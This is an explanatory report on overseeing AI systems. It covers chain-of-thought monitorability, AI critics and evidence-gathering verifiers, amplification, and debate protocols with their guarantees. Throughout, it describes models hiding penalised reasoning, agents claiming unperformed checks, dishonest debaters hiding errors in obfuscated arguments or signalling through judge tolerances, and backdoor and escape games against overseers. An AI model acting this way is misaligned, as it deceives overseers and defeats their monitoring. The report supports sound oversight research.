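Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of written reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. When a user asks an ordinary model to explain itself, the explanation is shaped by the same training to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Reasoning models learn to write out their reasoning before answering, and developers usually reward the result without grading the reasoning directly, so training puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good.

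Suppose a developer notices the sentence "These look like old tests, so I'll skip them" and starts deducting points for it. The model can avoid the deduction by reading the folder or by leaving out the sentence. Leaving out the sentence is much less work, so training could produce a model that skips just as many files but no longer says so. Davies and Bearman warn of this effect, citing research at OpenAI by Baker and colleagues. The developer would do better to score coverage from the record and leave the reasoning unscored. This approach is hard to combine with step-by-step verification if the developer uses the verifier's marks to train the same reasoning that overseers want to read as evidence.

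Reasoning can still become hard to read when it isn't graded, because a reward for the final answer doesn't directly encourage clear writing. Young cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its reasoning after being trained this way.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company says it is fairly confident that its grading put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and it is still investigating some of the changes.

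In the system card's tests where nobody told Astra to avoid detection, readers of its reasoning did worse than readers of GPT-5.6 Sol's at most reasoning lengths. Much of the gap came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none, and the gap narrowed but did not close when its reasoning was longer. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning it wrote gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. Its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so readers who saw only the output did better than with the predecessor.

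Astra also got much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can control what its reasoning looks like, an overseer has less reason to take that reasoning at face value, though this ability doesn't show that Astra misrepresents its reasoning.

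Astra can also do far more without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task the model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. That weakens METR's argument, since fewer tasks now require the model to write down its work. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it had found the model more likely than its predecessor to respect safety and security restrictions.

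Other developers report similar problems. Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though it still considers the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, although its own scores for unfaithful thinking have been improving.

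| What Davies and Bearman looked for | What all three companies disclose |
|---|---|
| Outside access to the raw reasoning and details of the model's design | Part |
| How readable the reasoning is | Part |
| How faithful it is, on several kinds of test | Part |
| How much harmful behaviour monitors miss | Part |
| How much the reasoning helps monitors | Full |

The companies use different tasks and scores, so their results aren't comparable even with full disclosure. Most of the tests are also private, so outsiders can't repeat them. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders, such as independent evaluators and governments, access to the raw reasoning. Some companies have already given METR this access for a trial assessment.

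The manager may see only a summary of the reasoning, because some providers show customers that instead of the original. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that a summary can leave out doubts and corrections and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. It could easily leave out the line about skipping the old tests.

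## AI critics, and who evaluates the evaluators

The manager can also ask a second AI system to find faults in the adviser's answer. A simple critic receives the question and the answer and returns comments in ordinary language, each attached to a passage, such as "This line checks permission only for the first account in the batch." She can then look at that one line instead of 200 files.

A critic can miss a real fault or invent one. Suppose the code has 10 faults and the critic makes 12 comments, 8 of which each identify a different fault. It has found 80% of the faults (its recall), and 67% of its comments are right (its precision). If it comments more freely, recall usually rises and precision falls. The manager can investigate an invented fault and reject it, but the critic's comments give her no sign of the faults it missed.

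### The first trained critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries. They paid people to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, then had other people look for faults. People who saw eight comments from the model found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone. The help didn't seem to make people less careful, since the summary writers judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it.

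The same model could also classify a summary as flawed or not. Saunders and colleagues found signs that it detected more flaws than it could describe, and they saw no clear trend of this gap narrowing in larger models. An overseer can't do much with "something is wrong here" unless the model also gives her a specific flaw to check, such as "line 40 skips the second account".

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was fairly easy because they knew where the bug was. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

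CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But CriticGPT also invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more invented ones. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer.

CriticGPT's lead is less clear on unplanted bugs in ChatGPT's code. The paper's abstract reports that people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques. A person had already found each of these bugs, so the test couldn't show how well CriticGPT does on bugs that people miss.

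### A reviewer for every code change at OpenAI

By late 2025, an AI reviewer was checking every proposed code change inside OpenAI. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave it access to the whole code base and let it run code. With this access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than a reviewer that saw only the changed lines. They also accepted that it would miss some faults, because engineers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. They want comments for which this value is high:

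P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose it costs $30 to check a comment, and a false alarm does another $20 of damage. If a comment would save $200 when correct, it is worth making when it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If the bug could cost the company $100,000, a 0.05% chance is enough. A reviewer that applied the 23% threshold everywhere would withhold nearly all its doubts about the batch endpoint.

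Trębacz and colleagues prefer the opposite balance when a critic grades code during training. They want to catch as many mistakes as possible and can accept false alarms. But too many false alarms would leave little to train on, as with the 500-step chain.

Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. These figures don't measure how often the comments were correct, because an engineer may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a comment that was right. In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was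 wrong and discovered only after an hour that it was right.

The figures also don't show how many faults the reviewer missed in the changes it passed without comment. OpenAI has seen fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, which is encouraging. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, so a misunderstanding that causes a bug may also stop the reviewer from noticing it. So far the reviewer has been about as useful on AI-written code as on human code. But when the researchers gave it less computing time, it lost accuracy faster on AI-written code.

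### Verifiers that gather their own evidence

A critic that sees only the question and the answer can't tell whether the adviser opened the files. Newer verifiers investigate for themselves. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents one called Sauron. It receives the user's request, the agent's reply, the log, the files and data as the agent left them, and a list of criteria. In one example, a user asked an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report. The agent replied that it had updated the report. Sauron had 30 criteria to check, including whether the report's total for Amazon purchases matched the account data.

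1. A small model groups the criteria that probably depend on the same evidence.
2. An investigator searches the log and the files in short extracts. It finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent had retrieved.
3. It submits each finding as a claim with the exact place it came from.
4. A separate checker opens that place. A program compares exact values, while a model that sees only the claim and the passage judges claims that need interpretation. The checker sends back any claim that fails, with a reason.
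5. The investigator proposes a verdict, here "unmet", and another step accepts it only if the verified claims support it.
6. Sauron saves the verdict with a receipt that lists the evidence.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria from 100 runs that people had already judged. Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of the criteria it marked as unmet were in fact unmet. Gandalf, the strongest rival, scored 94% and 90% on the same measures. Sauron cost about $3 per run and Gandalf about $4. The researchers then planted failures in other runs, including false claims of success, and compared each altered run with a clean version.

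| Verifier | Planted failures caught | Clean versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, given the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, given the full log | 74% | 7% |

Most of Sauron's advantage seems to come from reading the log. Without the log, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.15, from 0.96 to 0.81. Removing the separate check on claims lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%, so a developer on a tight budget might reasonably skip that check.

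Real errors are harder to find than planted ones. On logs of agents repairing software, Sauron found 43% of the places where people had marked an error and got both the place and the type of error right for only 10%, though it still beat the other verifiers.

Sauron depends on somebody writing the list of criteria. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model writes it. One model breaks the agent's argument into claims. Another lists what the task requires without seeing the agent's answer or log, so the agent can't reduce its goal to, say, passing the supplied tests. A critic then looks for a case that meets every listed requirement but fails the task, or a correct solution that the list would reject. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, a second runs it, and a third reviews the evidence. A check that crashes never counts as a pass. An ordinary program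 then combines the results into one of five verdicts: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted.

Agent-as-a-Verifier judged recorded attempts at computer tasks, with five attempts per task. On the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, its top choice included a successful one 30 times. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores each attempt, chose a successful one 24 times with the same model and about 28 times in its best published set-up. But Agent-as-a-Verifier got credit whenever any of the attempts tied for first place was successful, and a method with only a few possible verdicts probably produces more ties.

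The verifier can also send its objections to an agent that is still working. With these objections, one agent solved 73 of 87 computer tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. The process also took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the agent would do as well with the extra computing time but without the verifier.

In one case, the verifier found a fault that the benchmark's grader had missed. The agent had written a fast program for a calculation on small matrices, and the grader tested it on only one matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one that made the program break the task's stated condition.

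### The verifier is an adviser too

When a verifier reports "all 30 criteria met", the overseer hasn't seen the investigation behind that judgement. The verifier can skip work and claim to have done it, like the agents that approved files they had never opened. Sauron and Agent-as-a-Verifier make this harder by not letting an unfinished check produce a pass. Sauron, for example, marks a criterion as unmet if the investigator runs out of budget before settling it. The overseer can also open a few receipts at random, or plant failures to see how many the verifier catches.

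These safeguards don't help when the verifier completes a bad check. In one task that Sun and colleagues examined, an agent had to find the document fifth most similar to a query but ranked the documents wrongly. The verifier checked the answer against that same ranking and passed the answer with a nearly perfect score. A stronger model in the same roles returned "partial" instead. But both models approved a repaired database after checking it against the agent's own repair. Both also rejected a correct program because it loaded a standard library that the task hadn't listed.

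An overseer could add a third system to check the second, but then somebody has to check the third. She can stop once she reaches something she can judge without another AI, such as an outcome, an exact comparison by a program, or a question small enough to answer herself.

### Breaking a large judgement into small ones

Two proposals from 2018 are meant to keep every question that small. In iterated amplification, from Christiano and colleagues, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among copies of a model. Developers then train the next model to give the combined answer directly. Suppose the 200 files are in 20 folders of ten, and the question is whether any request can take money from an account without permission.

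1. A person answers the question for single files, and developers train model A to imitate those answers.
2. For each folder, the person asks model A about the ten files and combines its answers. Developers train model B to answer for a whole folder.
3. For the whole service, the person asks model B about the 20 folders and combines its answers.

The person never has to combine more than 20 short answers. Another round of training could produce a model C that answers questions about a whole service, and the person could then use it to judge a company with 20 services.

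Dividing a review by file makes it easy to miss a problem that spans several files. Suppose the batch endpoint checks permission for only the first account, and a file in another folder transfers the money on the assumption that every account has been checked. "This file checks permission" and "this file relies on an earlier check" are both true, and a person who combines them may wrongly conclude that the service is safe. To catch the flaw, someone has to know to ask which accounts each file checks.

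Recursive reward modelling, from Leike and colleagues, trains models with scores instead of imitation. People might first score a model on finding the line where a file checks permission, which they can confirm in seconds. They then use that model to help them score a second one on reviewing whole endpoints, and use both to help them score the adviser's verdict on the release. The key assumption, according to Saunders and colleagues, is that the helper's task is easier to evaluate than the original one. If people overlook batches when they score the first helper, they may train every later model to overlook them too.

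### Judging critiques of critiques

People can also judge a critique of the work instead of the work itself. A critique of a hard proof points to the steps that matter, so it may be easier to judge than the proof. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging keeps getting easier with each further level of critique, such as a critique of a critique.

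The researchers recruited 32 graduates and gave them five exams of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions. At the first level of criticism, participants read two answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique, and chose an answer. At the second level, participants also read two first-level critiques before choosing. Because each level takes more total work, the researchers also took a majority vote among first-level critiques, using about the same total effort as one second-level judgement.

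| Exam | First answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Accuracy rose at every level, and people became faster on four of the five exams. But a critique of critiques beat the vote by at most four percentage points, or two or three questions out of 64, so much of the improvement may come simply from having more opinions to compare. A third level of criticism added two correct answers in maths and four in English reading.

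The most important case for oversight is when people judge an AI system that is better than they are. In this case, people alone got 44% of the hard maths questions right. When they judged critiques of critiques from the small model Qwen2.5-7B, their accuracy fell from 56% at the second level to 55% at the third. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B, it fell from 70% to 66%. On an English exam with the small model, it fell from 67% to 64%. These differences of one to three questions are too small to prove that the third level is harder, but they don't support the claim that it is easier. The models were also weak at higher levels of criticism.

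### How errors accumulate

Suppose a final verdict is right only if five layers of judgement are all right, and each layer is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the verdict is right 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. When five critics read the same code, however, only one of them has to find the fault. For a given accuracy, shared errors therefore raise the chance of a correct verdict in the first case and lower the chance of finding the fault in the second.

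| | Errors independent | All fail on the same cases | No two fail on the same case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five layers must be right | 59% | 90% | 50% |
| One of the five is enough | 99.999% | 90% | 100% |

If all five layers use the same model, the middle column may be closest to the truth. The layers then fail on the same cases, so a chain of judgements does better than the simple calculation suggests. But if the critics serve as backups, the last four catch no errors that the first misses.

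The 90% may not last either if a developer uses the critics' verdicts as a training reward, because the adviser can learn to produce more of the cases in which all the critics fail.

### The odds of overseeing a stronger system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. They measure strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess:

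P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

A player rated 400 points below the opponent wins about one game in 11. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent in four games, because a lead in general ability may not mean an equal lead in a particular game.

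In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues estimated this overall chance for a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
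|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate does best, partly because more capable judges did better and more capable debaters did not get better at misleading them. With backdoors, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but those that worked were no harder to spot.

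Adding small steps doesn't always help. Suppose each side gains one point in the game for each extra point of general ability. Two equally capable models would each win half the time in an even game, but the overseer might have a 400-point head start in a game that favours oversight.

| Steps to cover a gap of 400 points | Even game | Overseer has a 400-point head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
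| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

In the even game, every additional step is another chance to fail, and the smaller gaps between steps don't make up for it. When the overseer has a head start, two steps are best. Finding tasks that favour the overseer may therefore be more useful than adding steps.

These percentages are not reliable forecasts for real systems. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and an AI that persuades its way out of a fictional company hasn't shown that it could escape from a real one. The calculation also treats the steps as independent.

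### The price of extra review

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, measured what more review costs when agents do ordinary coding work. They tested seven models on tasks with automatic graders. A cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, acted as the critic. It could run its own checks but not change the work, and the agent then revised the work using the critic's comments.

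On tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, one critic raised the solve rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on its instructions and what it could see. The total cost, including the agent's revisions, rose by 13% to 25%. On a second benchmark, the solve rate rose by 3.9 to 6.6 points and the cost by at most 4%. Rejecting the agent's first claim that it had finished and telling it to keep checking was less cost-effective, since this gained 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and raised the cost by 60% to 76%.

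The separate critic often helped by trying something the agent hadn't. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it, and declared it finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed. In another task, the critic found a real problem, but the agent ran out of time before fixing it.

Zhang and colleagues then added more critics, or more rounds of review by one critic.

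| Review | Terminal-Bench tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8% |
| One critic, one round | 62.7% |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% |

The first critic added 5.9 points, and three more added only 3.1 points combined while raising the total cost by a third. Four rounds did about as well as four critics but cost more, because the agent had to revise its work after each round.

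If each critic had an independent chance of rescuing a failed task, four of them should have raised the result to about 76%. Some of the remaining tasks may have been too hard for the agents, whatever the critics found. All four critics were also the same model, so they probably shared many errors. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a mix of critics from different developers.

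## Debate between two AI systems: the protocols and their guarantees

A critic's objection helps the manager only if she can tell whether it is right. If the critic writes that the batch endpoint skips a permission check, and the adviser answers that code in another file has already done the check, she may not know which to believe. But she could let them continue, with each reply narrowing the disagreement, until they disagree only about something she can look up herself. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions that people can't judge directly.

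### Following one line of argument

In the basic version, two AI systems see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped too early would have missed the passport problem or the express service, so the debate continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. A system that changes the subject loses. If the first system now suggests Hawaii, it has admitted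 that Alaska was not the best answer.

The debate leaves out most of what could be said about the two places, and it is good evidence about the rest only if both sides chose their best arguments. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two professional Go players is stronger by watching one game.

A counting problem shows more precisely how a dispute narrows. Suppose the payments service has 1,024 entry points, and an AI adviser reports that exactly 1,000 of them check permission correctly. The true number is 999. A second system, the challenger, disputes the report.

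1. The adviser has to give a count for each half of the list, and the two counts must add up to 1,000. It says 500 and 500, but the true counts are 500 and 499.
2. The challenger disputes the second half.
3. The adviser splits that half into two groups of 256, with counts that add up to 500, and the challenger picks a group whose count is wrong.
4. After ten splits, one entry point is left. The two systems disagree about whether it checks permission, and the judge looks.

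The judge does ten additions and examines one entry point instead of 1,024. If the adviser's first count had been right, it could have given the true count at every level, and the challenger could not have won. Doubling the list would add only one level. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting prime numbers. Nobody could test every number below 2¹⁰⁰, but a debate about how many are prime would take 100 levels and one test at the end.

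### The original theorem

Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this program can solve only problems in the class P, but it can handle the larger class NP if someone else gives it an answer and supporting evidence to check.

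The program can decide every problem in PSPACE by judging a debate. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

The theorem requires debaters with unlimited computing power who always make the best possible move, and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that experiments are needed to find out whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a real debate. The judge also needs evidence she can trust, because two systems can't usefully debate the result of a coin flip if she never sees the coin.

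### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge has to inspect.

Their main technique is cross-examination. The adviser writes down the result of every step in its calculation, and the challenger gives the number of one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads that number, then checks the step's result against its two inputs:

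bits read ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a calculation with 1,024 steps, the judge reads ten bits to find the disputed step and three to check it, or 13 in all. For a trillion steps, she reads about 43.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can efficiently decide exactly those problems for which the judge's reading grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. No protocol can do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random which bits to read saves her only about three. They conclude that a million-bit question takes around 20 queries however complex the problem is, but that is really the minimum. Their formula gives 23 queries for a calculation of a million steps and 43 for one of a trillion, which is still very little reading.

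This theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows a fixed procedure without error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when the debaters' computing power is limited. The adviser still has to write out the whole calculation, so only the judge saves work. A bit is also a poor measure of human effort, because a lawyer may need an hour to give a yes-or-no answer on whether one paragraph of a contract is sound.

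### An error that neither side can find

In the counting example, the challenger won because it knew the right count for each half. Real challengers won't always know where the error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, with human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument so complicated that its fatal error is very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no remedy for them.

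Suppose the adviser supports "safe to release" with 100 subclaims, all of which have to be true. One is false, and neither the adviser nor the challenger can tell which. The challenger may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, such as money that went missing in a trial run. But to win, it has to name the false subclaim, and a random guess is right 1% of the time. If the false subclaim itself rests on 100 more with one hidden error, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. An adviser trained on the results would learn that such arguments nearly always win.

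The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because a sound argument with 100 true subclaims looks the same to her as a flawed one. In both cases, the challenger can't point to an error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical example credited to Barnes. A quick test shows that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime, but doesn't reveal the factors, which are hard to find. A dishonest adviser can claim that the number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into 100 ranges, and claim that none of them contains a factor. Both sides know that this is false, but the challenger can't say which range to look in. The original theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the factors.

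### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to require an argument so detailed that a person could judge every step. The challenger can then predict what the judge would think of each step and point to a bad one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate, which is based on this idea.

The honest side now needs only polynomial time, not much more than it would take to solve the problem, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as the task grows. For example, if an AI system drafted a contract, a person would look at the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or 1,000.

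During training, the debaters rely on what they have learned about human opinion, and only the judge's questions go to real people. After training, nobody judges the debates, and the user accepts the adviser's answer unless the challenger objects.

The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question. The oracle's answers define what is correct, so the judge can't be wrong about any individual step. If people consistently misjudge some kind of step, debate will reproduce the mistake.

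Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judges whose answers vary. In this case, the adviser states how likely the judge is to say yes at each step, and the judge settles a dispute by sampling many answers. The researchers also require that small errors in these probabilities have a limited effect on the final result, and a constant K sets the limit. The number of samples doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it can be huge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) reproduce the protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, and in their version the judge takes about 20 million samples of one disputed step when K equals 1. Constants in proofs are often much larger than anyone would need in practice.

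A bigger practical problem is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may be able to solve a problem with a short calculation, while an argument that people could judge is too long for it to write. For the payments service, the adviser would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. If each claim is split into 100 subclaims, and this is done three times, the lowest level has a million statements.

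### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short, branching argument but changes the second system's task. The second system (the "estimator") now only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the false one. The adviser (the "prover") then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

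Suppose the adviser claims that the service blocks unauthorised transfers, and the estimator puts the chance of this at 20%. A round then works like this:

1. The adviser says whether 20% is too low, too high or about right. It says "too low".
2. The adviser supports the claim with nine subclaims, each about a different security test. By an agreed rule, the claim holds if at least five of the nine are true. In fact, six are.
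3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the result into 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Having said "too low", the adviser scores this number minus 0.20. If it had said "too high", the sign would be reversed.
5. The adviser picks a subclaim to argue about next. The estimator's probability for that subclaim takes the place of the 20%.

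In the last round, a person answers the remaining question directly, and that answer replaces the random draw.

An estimator that gives accurate probabilities for the nine tests now loses 0.80, because every draw comes out "yes". To stay consistent with its 20%, it must make at least two of the six true subclaims come out false in 80% of the draws. If it spreads this error evenly, its probability for each of the six is about 27 percentage points too low. The adviser can choose one of these subclaims and say "too low" again. The error is now a third as large, so the protocol triples the rewards in the next round. An estimator that keeps lying therefore faces a larger loss later, and in the last round a person gives the answer.

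The same rules protect an honest estimator from the argument with 100 subclaims. The estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The overall claim then correctly gets a probability of zero, and each subclaim gets 99%. Suppose the adviser can't locate the error either, so it picks a subclaim at random and says "too low", and a person then judges that subclaim. The adviser gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average gain of zero.

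An honest adviser needs an argument that isn't too sensitive to any one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in each subclaim's probability change the combined answer with a probability of at most ρ × ε. The nine tests have a ρ of 3.

This definition comes from the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The earlier definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning how likely a subclaim is given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Anyone relying on the earlier theorem should therefore check whether their argument meets the corrected definition.

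The corrected theorem has two parts, for a debate with d levels:

- **Completeness:** If the adviser can answer every subclaim that may come up, and its argument is stable, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** For any adviser, there is an estimator with a limited amount of extra computing power that keeps the adviser's average reward to at most its share of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error.

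With a ρ of 3 and two levels, an honest adviser earns at least 1/27, or 0.037. An adviser that is right on only 60% of questions earns at most 0.022 plus the small error, so training should favour the honest one. Soundness doesn't require stability. An adviser with only unstable arguments may lose when it is right, but it can't use them to gain from being wrong.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the manager can't apply it to a single release. The estimator also has to adapt to the adviser it faces, and the bound on its computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. For nine subclaims that factor is about 134 million, and for 100 it is far more than any computer could handle. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for constructing one needs the true answers, so developers would have to find the estimator by ordinary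 training, which may not succeed.

Like doubly-efficient debate, this protocol treats human judgement as an oracle whose answers define the truth, but it needs the judge only in the last round.

### Ruling out delicate arguments

The three researchers who found and fixed the error have since published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The adviser again splits its claim into subclaims, but now says which are true. If the challenger shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the adviser loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there.

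If the adviser's claim is false, the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of picking a subclaim that the adviser got wrong. Here ρ is the same measure as before, which Li and colleagues connect with fractional block sensitivity.

| The adviser's argument | ρ | Chance of picking an error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Most of nine tests are valid, and six are said to be | 3 | 1 in 3 |
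| Most papers in a large field agree, and two-thirds are said to | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Most of 99 papers agree, and 50 are said to | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| All 100 steps are right | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| None of 200 files has a defect | 200 | 1 in 200 |

The last row is the manager's original question, the kind of argument the protocol handles worst. Random choice does no better here than it did in the spot checks, where she had little chance of finding a single bad file. She could ask for a weaker conclusion, such as "at most 10 of the 200 files have a defect". If the adviser says that all 200 are sound, at least 11 must be defective for the weaker conclusion to be false, so ρ falls to about 18. But the weaker conclusion still allows up to 10 defective files, and a thief needs only one hole to get in.

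Li and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust an argument that would fail if one fuzzy human judgement changed. This seems right for a survey of scientific papers, but a mathematical proof is supposed to depend on every step. The work on prover-estimator debate suggests using a proof assistant to check the mathematical parts and debate for the rest.

The new protocol's guarantee is stronger than the old one's because it applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. The challenger has to understand how the subclaims combine, but doesn't need to know which are false. But the chance of catching a false claim is the product of the chances at each level. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, it is at least 1 in 1,024, so the manager would need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of catching the adviser. Checking everything instead would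 take about 9.5 billion judgements, with 99 subclaims in each split.

She can't expect a protocol that needs far fewer queries. Li and colleagues prove that any method that treats human judgement as a black box needs a number of queries that grows in proportion to ρ^d, unless the problem has further structure to exploit.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the judge is never wrong. If a judge mistakenly rejected 1% of true statements, an honest adviser would lose about 30 of 3,000 debates. A dishonest one might lose only about three more because of real errors, so the manager could hardly tell the two advisers apart.

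### Winning honestly and still steering the judge

Even when the verdict is right, a debater may be able to choose among true arguments for it. Suppose the release has two serious defects, one introduced by each of two teams, and either would justify rejecting it. An adviser that prefers one team can win every debate by always citing the other team's defect. The manager correctly holds the release but forms a poor opinion of that other team.

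Holland and colleagues study this freedom in the version of doubly-efficient debate with a varying judge. The judge can only estimate a probability from samples, so she has to tolerate small discrepancies. When K is 1, she rules against the adviser only if its figure differs from her estimate by at least one part in 600. An adviser can shift its figure up or down by less than this to convey something unrelated to the question, and still win.

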